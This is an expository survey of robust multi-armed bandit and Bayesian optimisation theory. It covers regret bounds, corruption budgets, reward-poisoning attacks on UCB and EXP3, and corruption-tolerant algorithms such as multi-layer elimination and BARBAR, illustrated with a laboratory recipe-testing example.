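# Bandit learning and Bayesian optimisation under corrupted rewards, wrong models and shifted distributions

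## Bandit problems, regret and the assumptions that can fail

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses from a set of actions, or arms, whose rewards are uncertain. In each of T rounds it picks one arm and receives a reward, but does not learn what reward the other arms would have given. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay differently. Medical trials were the original application, and websites now use bandit algorithms to choose advertisements, headlines and search results. Bayesian optimisation, which engineers and chemists use to tune expensive experiments, addresses the same kind of problem over a large or continuous range of actions. Bandit algorithms have mathematical guarantees that depend on assumptions about how rewards arise, what shape the reward function has, and where the learner's conclusions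 will apply. Robust bandit theory is the study of how far these guarantees still hold when one of the assumptions is false.

A laboratory wants to find the growth medium in which a microbe produces the most of an enzyme. It has K candidate recipes and time for T tests. In each test, a technician grows one culture on one recipe and measures the yield on a scale from 0 to 1. Yields vary between cultures grown on the same recipe, so a single test gives only a rough estimate of that recipe's average yield. The laboratory sells the enzyme it produces during testing, so testing a poor recipe costs it money.

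### Regret and exploration

Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, starts with stochastic bandits, in which each arm has a fixed reward distribution and each play draws independently from it. The gap Δ of an arm is the best arm's mean reward minus its own. Regret is the reward lost over T rounds compared with always playing the best arm, which equals the sum over all arms of the gap times the number of plays. If the best recipe yields 0.70 on average and another yields 0.60, the second has a gap of 0.10, and 200 tests of it add 20 units of regret. The laboratory can't compute this figure because it doesn't know the means, so regret is a measure for the person analysing the algorithm.

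A laboratory that settles on the first recipe to do well may never learn that another is better, but if it keeps testing all of them equally, it will keep using the bad ones. A simple compromise is to test each of the K recipes N times, then use the one with the highest average for the rest of the T trials. After N tests, an average lies within order √(log T/N) of the true mean, so the testing phase adds at most about NK to the regret, and committing to the wrong recipe adds at most about T√(log T/N). Choosing N to balance the two gives regret of order T^(2/3)·(K log T)^(1/3). This is higher than necessary because the number of tests doesn't depend on the results, so a recipe that fails badly in its first twenty tests gets as many more as a close contender.

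Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithms adapt to the results. The standard version, UCB1, scores each arm by adding an allowance of √(2 log T/n) to its average reward so far, where n is the number of times the learner has played that arm, and then plays the arm with the highest score. Suppose T is 1,000, recipe A has averaged 0.62 over 400 tests and recipe B has averaged 0.55 over 100. Their scores are about 0.81 and 0.92, so the laboratory tests B next, despite its lower average. Each further test of B shrinks its allowance, so A will overtake it unless B's average rises enough.

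With high probability, every arm's true mean stays within the allowance of its observed average throughout the run. When this holds, any arm the rule picks has a score at least as high as the best arm's score, which is at least the best mean. The picked arm's score is also at most its own mean plus twice the allowance. So the gap Δ is at most twice the allowance, and rearranging bounds the arm's plays by n ≤ 8 log T/Δ². Each play adds Δ to the regret, so the arm contributes regret of order log T/Δ in total.

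This bound grows without limit as the gap shrinks, even though each play of a nearly best arm adds almost no regret. Splitting the arms at a threshold gap avoids this problem. Arms with gaps below the threshold add at most the threshold times T to the regret, and the rest add at most order K log T divided by the threshold. Choosing the threshold to minimise the total gives a bound of order √(KT log T) whatever the gaps are. Slivkins notes that Audibert and Bubeck (2010) later removed the logarithm, leaving √(KT).

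Successive Elimination, a form of phased elimination, has the same regret bounds as UCB1. It plays all surviving arms in turn and permanently drops an arm once its upper confidence bound falls below another arm's lower confidence bound.

No algorithm can do substantially better. For the √(KT) rate, Slivkins considers K coins, one of which lands heads slightly more often than the others. Telling a coin with bias of order ε from a fair one takes about 1/ε² flips, so finding the good coin takes about K/ε². If ε is around √(K/T), the learner runs out of rounds before finding it and loses order ε in each round, or √(KT) in total. The lower bound for the logarithmic rate goes back to Lai and Robbins (1985). It covers only algorithms that do at least tolerably on every problem, because an algorithm that always plays arm 1 has no regret when arm 1 is best. Lai and Robbins also built the first policies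 to attain the rate, but *Online Stochastic Linear Optimization under One-bit Feedback* (2015) describes them as quite involved, since each confidence bound depended on the entire sequence of past rewards. Agrawal (1995) needed only sample means, and Auer and colleagues (2002) proved a guarantee for finite T.

*UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* (2024) stresses that the logarithmic rate describes a fixed problem as T grows without limit, while the √(KT) rate describes the worst problem for a given T. The difference matters in a laboratory. With a gap of 0.10 and 1,000 tests, the logarithmic bound of 8 log T/Δ² is uninformative because it allows about 5,500 plays of the worse recipe, more than the total number of tests.

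### Linear rewards and contexts

A bound that grows with K is little use to a laboratory with a hundred thousand candidate recipes. In a linear bandit, the learner describes each action by a vector a of d numbers, such as the concentrations of d ingredients, and assumes that the mean reward is the inner product of a with an unknown vector θ. Testing one recipe then tells the learner something about all the others.

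θ is usually estimated by least squares, which picks the vector whose predictions have the smallest total squared error on the measurements so far, normally with a small penalty λ on the vector's length. The estimate is θ̂ = V⁻¹ Σ aₛyₛ, where yₛ is the reward observed in round s and V = λI + Σ aₛaₛᵀ. The uncertainty about a recipe a is proportional to √(aᵀV⁻¹a), which is small when earlier tests have covered similar mixtures. A linear UCB rule adds a multiple of this uncertainty to the predicted yield. Each measurement enters the sum in proportion to its size, so one extreme reading can shift the predictions for recipes that nobody has tested.

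*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) gives the regret rate on clean data as order d√T, with a lower bound that matches up to logarithmic factors. For a finite set of K actions, there is also a bound of order √(dT log K), which is smaller unless K is exponentially large in d.

In a contextual bandit the learner sees some information before it acts. The laboratory, for example, might know the sugar content of that morning's molasses delivery. The best recipe may differ from morning to morning, so the learner looks for a policy, a rule that maps contexts to actions, and regret compares the learner's reward with that of the best policy. If the mean reward is linear in features that combine context and recipe, the learner can still use least squares and the UCB rule. Slivkins places contextual bandits between stochastic and adversarial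 bandits because reward distributions may change from round to round, but only in ways that the observed contexts completely explain, which is a strong assumption.

### Gaussian-process bandits

Yields rarely rise in a straight line. A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions, and its kernel k(x, x′) states how strongly the values at two points x and x′ move together. For the laboratory, the kernel expresses the belief that similar recipes give similar yields. After t noisy tests the model has a posterior mean and variance at every recipe x:

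μₜ(x) = kₜ(x)ᵀ(Kₜ + σ²I)⁻¹yₜ

σₜ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₜ(x)ᵀ(Kₜ + σ²I)⁻¹kₜ(x)

Here yₜ holds the measurements, Kₜ holds the covariances among the tested recipes, kₜ(x) holds the covariances between x and those recipes, and σ² is the noise variance. The mean is a weighted sum of past measurements. The variance depends on which recipes the laboratory tested but not on the results, so a false reading reduces it exactly as much as a true one would.

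Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, analysed GP-UCB, which tests the point with the highest value of μₜ₋₁(x) + √βₜ·σₜ₋₁(x), where βₜ sets the width of the confidence bounds. Its regret bound depends on the information gain γ_T, much as bounds for linear bandits depend on dimension. This is the most that T observations can reduce uncertainty about the function, and it equals the maximum of ½ log det(I + σ⁻²K) over all sets of T points.

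By the argument used for UCB1, the regret in round t is at most 2√βₜ times the posterior standard deviation at the chosen point. Testing an uncertain point gains a lot of information, and the total gain cannot exceed γ_T, so the squared standard deviations over T rounds sum to at most a constant times γ_T. Total regret is therefore at most of order √(Tβ_Tγ_T).

The size of the regret bound depends on β_T, and so on the assumption about the reward function. If the function is a random draw from the GP itself and the domain is finite, β_T grows only logarithmically, and regret is of order √(Tγ_T) up to logarithms. Most of the robust versions instead assume that the function is fixed and unknown but has a bounded norm in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The RKHS norm measures how rough a function is relative to the kernel. Under this assumption the proof needs β_T of order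 γ_T, and the regret bound rises to order γ_T√T. Neither setting contains the other, since a random draw from a GP typically has infinite RKHS norm. *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020) reports the same two rates for GP Thompson sampling, which draws a function at random from the posterior and plays the best point for that draw.

Srinivas and colleagues bounded γ_T for three common kernels. The squared exponential kernel describes very smooth functions, and the Matérn kernel's parameter ν sets how smooth the functions are. The last column gives their bound multiplied by √T.

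| Kernel in d dimensions | Bound on γ_T | γ_T√T |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | d log T | d√T · log T |
| Squared exponential | (log T)^(d+1) | √T · (log T)^(d+1) |
| Matérn, with e = d(d+1)/(2ν + d(d+1)) | T^e · log T | T^(1/2+e) · log T |

The linear kernel recovers the rate for linear bandits up to a logarithmic factor. The last entry in the Matérn row grows more slowly than T only if d(d+1) < 2ν. At ν = 2.5, this condition holds in one dimension but fails in two, where the bound allows more regret than T rounds could produce.

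The constants are also conservative. Srinivas and colleagues found in their simulations that GP-UCB did better with βₜ at a fifth of its theoretical value. On temperature and traffic data from real sensors, it performed at least as well as the established heuristics, which had no regret bounds.

### Stochastic and adversarial rewards

All these rates assume that each arm's reward distribution stays fixed or changes only with a context that the learner can see. Adversarial bandits drop this assumption. An opponent may choose any sequence of rewards, and regret is measured against the single arm with the highest total reward in hindsight. The learner has to randomise, because an opponent who can predict the next arm can give it zero reward. The standard algorithm, EXP3, plays arms with higher estimated total rewards more often. Since it observes only the reward of the arm it plays, it divides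 that reward by the probability of playing that arm, which makes the estimates correct on average.

The best adversarial rate is √(KT), the same as the worst case for stochastic bandits, but the learner gives up the better rate on easy problems. With two arms, a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, log T/Δ is about 138 and √(KT) is about 1,414, ignoring constants. A learner that assumes past rewards predict future ones can nearly stop testing an arm once there is good evidence against it, while one that assumes an adversary has to keep checking because a bad arm may become good later. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, call the first approach overoptimistic and the second too pessimistic, and note that EXP3 cannot exploit input that is mostly stochastic.

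The sacrifice is partly avoidable. Zimmert and Seldin (2018) gave a single algorithm, Tsallis-INF, that attains both rates within constant factors and needs no advance information about whether the problem is stochastic or adversarial. Their guarantee concerns pseudo-regret, the expected loss relative to the arm that is best in expectation. Auer and Chiang (2016) had already shown that no algorithm can combine optimal pseudo-regret on stochastic problems with an optimal high-probability bound on adversarial ones. The adversarial guarantee is still useful, because Zimmert and Seldin also constructed adversarial environments in which UCB1 and Thompson sampling suffer almost linear regret.

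The adversarial model also fits the laboratory poorly because it treats the number the learner sees as the reward. If a sensor reads 0.1 for a culture that yielded 0.7, the laboratory still has 0.7 worth of enzyme to sell. The clean reward is what the environment produced, and the observed reward is the number that reached the learner. From here on, regret is defined using clean rewards unless otherwise stated. For linear rewards, Di and Gu show formally that if someone alters a measurement after seeing which action the learner took, no reward vector chosen beforehand can reproduce the result.

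### Altered rewards, wrong models, shifted conditions

Rewards can be corrupted by accident. Ezzerg, Bogunovic and Knoblauch (2025) give the examples of contaminated petri dishes, malfunctioning sensors and high-throughput processes that yield unreliable data. In each case the recorded result is wrong, though the recipe is as good as before. Corruption can also be malicious. Lykouris and colleagues describe bots that repeatedly trigger an advertisement without clicking on it, so that a competitor's advertisement looks better. Similarly, a supplier could tamper with a laboratory's tests of a rival's ingredient. The timing of false readings matters as much as their number. If the laboratory uses Successive Elimination, a few false readings early on can eliminate the best recipe permanently.

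Suppose instead that every reading is uncorrupted, but the laboratory has fitted a linear model to a yield that rises with sugar up to a point and then falls. No linear function has that shape, so no value of θ is correct. More tests shrink the confidence bounds around the wrong function, and the UCB rule may keep recommending the sweetest recipe because the fitted slope is positive. Uncorrupted data can eventually outweigh a limited number of false readings, but they can't remove this error while the laboratory keeps the linear model. A GP could fail in the same way if the true function is rougher than its kernel allows.

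The third failure happens when a recipe is used under different conditions from those it was tested in, even if the readings and the model are good. The laboratory grows its cultures at a steady 30°C, finds the best recipe for that temperature, and hands it to a factory whose tanks drift between 26 and 36°C. A recipe with a slightly lower peak that tolerates heat might have served the factory better. The same failure happens when last year's records come from one supplier's molasses and this year's policy has to work with another's, or when the best recipe sits on a narrow peak and the factory cannot weigh ingredients as precisely as the laboratory did. The laboratory has no data from the factory yet, so it has to decide how large a change to guard against.

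Ezzerg and colleagues divide robust Bayesian optimisation differently, into wrong models, perturbed inputs and bad observations, which puts the imprecise weighing in a category of its own. Under any such division, the categories are harder to tell apart in the lab than in theory. A technician who reads 0.2 where the model predicted 0.6 may be looking at a contaminated dish, a real dip in the yield curve, or the effect of a warm afternoon. The technician should discount the reading if the dish was contaminated, believe it and change the model if the dip is real, and keep it and record the temperature if the warmth caused it. A method that discounts surprising readings protects against contamination, but it also discounts good data when its predictions are poor.

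## What counts as corruption, and how little of it misleads a standard learner

Suppose a supplier wants the laboratory to drop a rival's recipe and tampers with the yield readings. How much damage this does depends on how many readings the supplier changes, how large the changes are, and how much the supplier knows about the laboratory's next test. Write cₜ(a) for the change the supplier would make in round t if the laboratory tested recipe a, and aₜ for the recipe it does test. The corruption budget C adds up the changes to readings that the laboratory takes:

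C = Σₜ |cₜ(aₜ)|

The worst-action corruption C∞ adds up the largest change planned in each round, for any recipe:

C∞ = Σₜ maxₐ |cₜ(a)|

If the supplier plans to lower recipe A by 0.3 and leave the others alone, and the laboratory tests B, the round adds 0.3 to C∞ and nothing to C. C never exceeds C∞, but it can be far smaller.

A strong adversary decides how to corrupt the reward after seeing which action the learner chose, like a bribed technician who reads the label on the flask before writing down the yield. A weak adversary commits before the learner draws its action, like a supplier who spikes an ingredient without knowing whether the laboratory will use it that day. A weak adversary may still know a great deal. In the model of Lykouris and colleagues, it sees all past choices, the rewards that every arm would give in the current round, and the probability that the learner will choose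 each arm, but not the outcome of the draw. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, call this adversary "medium" and keep "weak" for one that ignores the learner's behaviour altogether.

### Timing and measure

Wang and colleagues argue that timing makes the two models fundamentally different, even though C and C∞ look similar. To make the best arm look worse than the runner-up, a strong adversary needs to act only when the learner plays the best arm, which may soon become rare. An adversary who must commit without knowing the learner's choice has to lower the best arm's reward in all T rounds.

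*Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) shows that the difference between strong and weak adversaries can be described without mentioning timing. In the paper's first view, the adversary picks one number per round, which limits how far the played action's mean reward may move. A strong adversary picks the number after the action and a weak one picks it before, and in both cases the total corruption is the sum of these numbers. In the second view, every adversary commits before the action to a change for each possible action, and the only difference is whether total corruption is measured as C or C∞.

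One view can be converted into the other. A strong adversary must follow some rule that turns the history and the chosen action into a change in the reward. If it applied that rule to every possible action in advance, the chosen action's reward would change by the same amount as if it had waited to see the action, so the total is C. A weak adversary must pick a limit that holds whichever action is chosen. This is the same as planning a change no larger than the limit for every action, so the total is C∞. A regret bound in terms of C is therefore a guarantee against strong adversaries, and one in terms of C∞ is a guarantee against weak ones.

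The distinction disappears if the learner doesn't randomise. An adversary who knows the algorithm can then compute the next action and corrupt only that action's reward, which makes C∞ equal to C. A learner therefore has to randomise to get any extra protection against weak adversaries.

Earlier work on linear bandits used three further measures, which Liu and colleagues put in order alongside C and C∞. The last two columns below show all five measures for two cases, each with a run of 100 tests. In the first, one reading is off by 1 and the rest are correct. In the second, the supplier plans to lower recipe A by 0.2 in every round, but the laboratory tests A only once.

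| Measure | Definition | One reading off by 1 | A lowered by 0.2 throughout, tested once |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Σₜ \|cₜ(aₜ)\| | 1 | 0.2 |
| C∞ | Σₜ maxₐ \|cₜ(a)\| | 1 | 20 |
| C_sq | √(T Σₜ cₜ(aₜ)²) | 10 | 2 |
| C_sq,∞ | √(T Σₜ maxₐ cₜ(a)²) | 10 | 20 |
| C_ms | T · max over t and a of \|cₜ(a)\| | 100 | 20 |

C is always the smallest and C_ms the largest. C_sq,∞ is at least as large as both C∞ and C_sq, but either of those two can be the larger, as the columns show. C_ms suits a wrong model, whose error for a given action is the same in every round, but it overstates a rare fault, because one bad reading counts as much as 100 equally bad ones.

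### Size, number and share

All five measures depend on the size of the changes. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the amount of contamination, C, from the number of rounds the attacker alters. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no change can exceed 1, so the amount is at most the number of altered rounds. The number can be much larger than the amount, since a budget of 10 allows ten rewards that are wrong by 1 or a thousand that are wrong by 0.01. If rewards are unbounded, capping the number of altered rounds doesn't cap the amount.

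Some papers use C for the number of corrupted rounds. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2026), for example, studies a learner that infers a person's objective from their choices. There, C is the number of rounds in which the person chose suboptimally, no matter how bad the choice was.

A contamination fraction η limits the share of readings that an adversary may replace with arbitrary values. With η at 0.01, the adversary can replace 10 readings out of 1,000, or 10,000 out of a million. Because this limit grows with the number of readings, more data alone will not solve the problem, whereas correct readings can eventually outweigh corruption with a fixed total budget.

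Definitions also differ on whether the limit on corruption applies to every run or only on average. Lykouris and colleagues require the total to stay within the limit in every run, whereas *Adversarially Robust Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithm with Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds* (2022) defines the corruption level as an expected value. An adversary limited only on average could do nothing in most runs and corrupt the rewards heavily in a few.

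### Clean and observed scoring

Papers also differ in which rewards count towards regret. In *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (2020), corruption affects only the feedback, and regret depends on the clean losses, as it does for the laboratory. Lykouris and colleagues instead treat the altered number as both the feedback and the reward.

Switching from one to the other can change regret a lot. Suppose two recipes have mean yields of 0.6 and 0.5, and the supplier plans to lower every reading of the better one by 0.2 over a million tests. A laboratory that always uses the worse recipe has clean regret of 100,000. Its regret on observed rewards is zero, because the better recipe would have averaged 0.4. C is also zero, because the laboratory never takes a reading that the supplier would have altered, but C∞ is 200,000.

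Corruption changes the total reward of any fixed arm by at most C∞ and the learner's own total by at most C. Regret is the difference between two such totals, so regret computed from the corrupted rewards differs from regret computed from the true rewards by at most C∞ + C, which is no more than 2C∞.

If a regret bound already contains a term of order C∞, switching between observed and clean regret changes only the constant. A bound without such a term may no longer hold after the switch. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) points out that an adversarial algorithm such as EXP3 has observed regret of order √T at any level of corruption. No algorithm can guarantee this for clean regret, because an adversary with a large enough budget can hide which arm is best. So when two papers report different rates, the difference may come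 from the type of regret or the definition of C rather than from the algorithms.

### Steering a learner to a chosen arm

Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, asked how much a strong adversary has to change rewards in total to make a learner play one suboptimal arm, the target, in almost every round. This would be easy for an adversary who knew the arms' mean rewards. Whenever the learner plays another arm, the adversary lowers the reward by enough to bring that arm's mean just below the target's, and it leaves the target's own rewards unchanged. The learner then faces what looks like an ordinary problem in which the target is the best arm. If its algorithm has logarithmic regret, it will play each of the other arms only about log T times in T rounds, and the adversary has to alter only those rewards. Raising the target's rewards instead would take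 far more corruption, because a successful attack would mean altering the reward in nearly every round.

In the example with yields of 0.6 and 0.5, suppose the laboratory uses UCB1, and yields vary little enough that no altered reading falls below zero. The better recipe appears to have a mean of 0.4, which is 0.1 below the other. By UCB1's bound of 8 ln T/Δ², the laboratory uses the better recipe in at most about 11,000 of the million tests. At 0.2 per altered reading, C is about 2,200. The laboratory spends the remaining 989,000 tests on the worse recipe and loses 0.1 on each, so its regret is about 99,000. By the same bound, its regret without the attack would have been at most about 1,100. A longer run favours the supplier even more, because over 100 million tests C rises by only a third, to about 2,900, while regret grows to about 10 million.

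The plan to lower the better recipe's reward in every round still has a C∞ of 200,000. But UCB1 doesn't randomise, so a supplier who can calculate its next choice could plan changes for only the 11,000 rounds that matter and bring C∞ down to 2,200 as well. Wang and colleagues' point that a weak adversary must corrupt rewards in all T rounds applies only when the learner's choices are unpredictable.

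A real adversary wouldn't know the means either. Jun and colleagues' attack estimates them from the clean rewards, which the adversary sees before altering them. Each time the learner plays a non-target arm, the adversary subtracts just enough to keep that arm's average below the target's by a margin. The margin allows for error in the estimates and shrinks as the learner plays the target more often. Jun and colleagues proved that the total amount subtracted is logarithmic in T against both UCB and ε-greedy. The ε-greedy algorithm usually plays the arm with the highest average but picks one at random with a small, decreasing probability.

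The simulations of the attack used two arms and normally distributed rewards. With a gap of 0.1 between the arms' mean rewards and a standard deviation of 0.1, ε-greedy played the worse arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack, compared with 6 without it. UCB played the worse arm in all but two of ten million rounds under attack, compared with 156 without it. Much of the corruption against UCB came near the start, when an arm has few observed rewards and one large change can hold its average down for a long time. Lykouris and colleagues note that corrupting the first O(log T) rounds is also enough to make Successive Elimination drop the best arm.

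Jun and colleagues designed a separate attack for each algorithm. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) gives an attack that doesn't require knowing the learner's algorithm. When the learner plays a non-target arm, the adversary calculates an upper confidence bound on how much better that arm is than the target, and subtracts it from the reward. With high probability the bound exceeds the true difference, so the target looks best to any learner. The proof assumes only that the learner would have logarithmic regret on clean data, and the total amount subtracted is again logarithmic.

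Liu and Shroff tested their attack on ε-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling for 100,000 rounds with two arms. Against each algorithm, plays of the target arm grew in proportion to the number of rounds, while the total change to the rewards grew roughly logarithmically. UCB required the largest total change because it kept returning to the arm that looked worse, and the attack had to alter the reward each time. Their general attack needed slightly more total change than Jun and colleagues' algorithm-specific attacks against ε-greedy and much more against UCB, so an attacker benefits from knowing the algorithm.

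Liu and Shroff also considered learners that update in batches, such as a news site that collects clicks all day and revises its recommendations overnight. The adversary can see the whole batch and calculate small changes that will make the learner choose the target next. In 1,000 simulated trials with five arms and 1,000 rounds of data, every attack succeeded, even though the target was the worst arm. They measured the size of both the changes and the original rewards by the square root of the sum of squares. The changes were less than 10% of the size of the original rewards for ε-greedy, 5% for Thompson sampling and 2% for UCB.

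In these experiments the adversary could alter a reading by any amount, which isn't realistic for a yield that has to lie between 0 and 1. Rangi and colleagues show that limiting the readings doesn't prevent the attack. Their adversary reports a reward of zero whenever the learner plays anything but the target, and the total corruption is still of order log T. They also prove that when rewards are bounded, no attack can mislead UCB with a smaller order of corruption. Whatever rewards it sees, UCB eventually plays every arm at least log(t/2) times by round t, so a smaller amount of corruption has little effect on each arm's average.

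Without the limit, misleading UCB takes even less corruption. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) gives an attack whose total corruption grows only as √(log T), and proves that this is close to the minimum. If the adversary knows T, it can lower an arm's first reading by a little more than 3σ√(log T), where σ measures the noise. That one change keeps the arm's score below the target's for the rest of the run. This doesn't work on ε-greedy, which keeps playing the arm at random and collecting new readings, so the corruption needed there remains of order Δ log T.

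Algorithms designed for adversarial rewards are also vulnerable to a strong adversary. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) shows how to steer any such algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than T towards a target arm. Against EXP3, the attack needs total corruption of order √T if the target's reward always stays some fixed distance above the minimum, and of order T^(3/4) in general. This is more than the log T needed against UCB, because EXP3 keeps playing arms that look bad. EXP3's regret guarantee doesn't protect it, because the guarantee applies to the rewards the learner observes, and EXP3 can have low regret on those while playing the target in almost every round.

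Liu and Shroff concluded that no algorithm with good regret on clean data can withstand this kind of attack. A year earlier, Lykouris and colleagues had published an algorithm that tolerates corruption. The results are compatible because Liu and Shroff's attacker acts after the learner has chosen an action, whereas Lykouris and colleagues' adversary must act before their algorithm makes its random choice. Their adversary therefore uses part of its budget on rounds in which the learner plays a different action from the one it corrupted.

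## Choosing among a few arms under a corruption budget

A laboratory that knew the total corruption C in advance could protect Successive Elimination by dropping recipes more slowly. The corruption can move the average of n readings by at most C/n. Lykouris and colleagues add this amount to the usual allowance for noise, about √((log T)/n), and the best recipe then survives with high probability however the adversary distributes the corruption. Ruling out a recipe with gap Δ takes about (log T)/Δ² tests because of noise and about C/Δ more because of possible corruption. Each test adds Δ to the regret, so the recipe adds about (log T)/Δ + C in total.

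This works even against a strong adversary, because the proof depends only on changes to readings that the laboratory takes. But the laboratory has to choose C in advance. It loses the guarantee if C is too low, and it keeps worse recipes in use longer than necessary if C is too high. With C set at 1,000, a recipe with a gap of 0.1 stays in use for at least about 20,000 tests, even when every reading is correct.

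Multi-layer elimination, BARBAR and Tsallis-INF don't need this figure. All three choose arms at random, so a weak adversary cannot predict their choices, and their guarantees are in terms of C∞. Below, S is the sum of 1/Δ over every arm except the best, so the standard regret on clean data is about S log T.

### Layers of elimination

Suppose the laboratory keeps two notebooks, a fast one and a slow one, and runs Successive Elimination separately in each. Before each test, a technician picks the slow notebook with probability 1/C∞ and the fast one otherwise. The technician then tests the next recipe in that notebook and records the reading only there.

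The supplier must commit to its changes before the draw, so each unit of corruption has a 1/C∞ chance of reaching the slow notebook, and on average at most one unit gets there in total. Adapting to earlier results doesn't improve the supplier's odds. Lykouris and colleagues prove that the slow notebook receives at most ln(1/δ) + 3 units with probability at least 1 − δ. If δ is 0.001, that is about 10 units, whether the supplier's budget is 100 or 100,000. An extra allowance of order (log T)/n covers this amount, whereas a single elimination process would need C/n.

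The slow notebook is therefore more reliable. Whenever the technician rules out a recipe in the slow notebook, they also cross it out of the fast one, but never the other way round. If the fast notebook has no recipes left, the technician tests any recipe that remains in the slow one.

On clean data, both notebooks identify the best recipe, and the regret is about twice that of using a single notebook. Under attack, the fast notebook may eliminate the best recipe almost immediately and recommend a bad one until the slow notebook rules it out. Ruling it out takes about log T/Δ² tests of the bad recipe in the slow notebook. Only one round in every C∞ goes to the slow notebook, and those rounds are shared among up to K recipes, so this takes about K·C∞·log T/Δ² rounds in total. If the laboratory uses the bad recipe throughout, it loses about K·C∞·log T/Δ.

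This loss is large for a small amount of tampering. Suppose two recipes differ in mean yield by 0.1, the laboratory runs a million tests, and the corruption budget is 100. Ignoring constants, the slow notebook needs about 1,400 tests of the worse recipe. Because it alternates between the two recipes and is used in one round in 100, this may take 276,000 rounds, and the laboratory would lose about 27,600 units of yield.

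The two-notebook version still requires knowing C∞ to set the odds of the draw. To avoid needing it, Lykouris and colleagues use about log₂ T layers, or 20 for a million tests, and choose layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). A layer that rules out a recipe removes it from every faster layer. Because the probabilities halve from one layer to the next, some layer's probability is within a factor of two of 1/C∞, whatever C∞ is, and that layer serves as the slow notebook. Faster layers may be wrong until it finishes. Slower layers are also reliable and add only their ordinary regret.

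The resulting bound on expected regret is of order S·(K·C∞ + log T)·log(KT), and a bound that holds with high probability has another logarithm. The corruption multiplies the clean regret because the reliable layer does all of its ordinary learning at a rate of one test per C∞ rounds. The bound can be somewhat smaller if the adversary spreads its changes over many arms, because the regret from a given arm depends only on the corruption of that arm and of the best one.

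### BARBAR: sampling without elimination

*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* replaces the product with a sum. Its algorithm, BARBAR, never drops an arm (the name stands for "Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse"). It works in epochs and gives each arm a number of tests that depends on how bad the arm looked in the previous epoch:

nᵢ = λ/Δ̂ᵢ²

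Here Δ̂ᵢ is the latest estimate of arm i's gap and λ is a large constant times a logarithm. A recipe with an estimated gap of 0.5 gets 4λ tests, and one with a gap of 0.1 gets 100λ. The epoch lasts N rounds, where N is the sum of the nᵢ. In each round the laboratory picks recipe i with probability nᵢ/N, so the supplier doesn't know which recipe is coming.

At the end of epoch m, the laboratory divides each recipe's total reading by nᵢ to get an average rᵢ. It then sets a standard r*, the highest value of rᵢ − Δ̂ᵢ/16 among the recipes. The deduction stops a recipe with few tests from setting the standard by luck. Each recipe's new gap estimate is r* − rᵢ or 2^(−m), whichever is larger. The laboratory then discards the readings and carries only the estimates into the next epoch. A recipe that looked bad because of false readings still gets some tests in the next epoch, and if those are clean,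 its estimate recovers.

To see why corruption adds to the regret instead of multiplying it, suppose that the changes planned for any one recipe during an epoch total at most Cₘ. The laboratory tests recipe i in a share nᵢ/N of the rounds, so it collects at most about Cₘ·nᵢ/N of those changes. Dividing by nᵢ tests gives an error of at most about Cₘ/N in the recipe's average. This bound doesn't depend on nᵢ, so a recipe the laboratory rarely tests is no easier to misrepresent than the leader. The proof allows twice this error to cover bad luck in the draws.

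An error of order Cₘ/N can hide a gap only if the gap is of that order or smaller. The next epoch may therefore test a bad recipe far too many times, but each of those tests loses at most about Cₘ/N. That epoch has at most 4N planned tests of any one recipe, so the resulting loss is of order Cₘ, regardless of the epoch's length. Corruption late in a run distorts a longer epoch, but it is also averaged over more readings, so it causes a smaller error.

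Some of the error carries over into later epochs because each new estimate depends slightly on the previous one. Its influence falls by a factor of eight per epoch, while the possible number of tests rises only fourfold. The loss from an old error therefore at least halves each time, and the total remains a constant multiple of Cₘ. Adding up the epochs gives order C∞ for each recipe, or K·C∞ for all of them. With high probability, the whole regret is at most of order

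K·C∞ + S·log T·log(K log T/δ)

where δ is the probability of failure. The first term has the same order as the cost of elimination with a known budget, although BARBAR doesn't know the budget.

The factor K reflects how the algorithm behaves. Suppose one recipe yields 1 and the other K − 1 yield nothing. After several clean epochs, the laboratory runs nearly all its tests on the good recipe. The supplier then makes that recipe read zero for one entire epoch, which uses about N of the corruption budget. Every recipe now looks equally good, so every estimated gap falls to the minimum and BARBAR gives all K recipes the same large number of tests in the next epoch. It tests each worthless recipe at least about N times and loses order K·C∞ in total.

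Extra information can remove the factor. If the laboratory knows the budget, it can lengthen each epoch with additional tests of the current leader. The other recipes then make up a smaller share of the tests, so a smaller share of their readings is false. If it knows the smallest gap Δ, it can give every recipe except the leader a fixed λ/Δ² tests per epoch, so that a successful attack promotes only one bad recipe instead of all of them. If it knows that the tampering happens only at the start of the run, ordinary elimination is enough, provided it restarts at rounds 2, 4, 8 and so on. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* leaves open whether an algorithm can do as well without any of this information.

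The paper compares BARBAR with multi-layer elimination on a problem where every gap is √(K/T), the standard hard case for clean data, which makes S about √(KT). BARBAR's bound stays at that order, up to logarithms, until C∞ reaches √(T/K), which is about 316 for ten recipes and a million tests. The multi-layer bound is K^(3/2)·C∞·√T, which is worse than the clean rate even when C∞ is a small constant.

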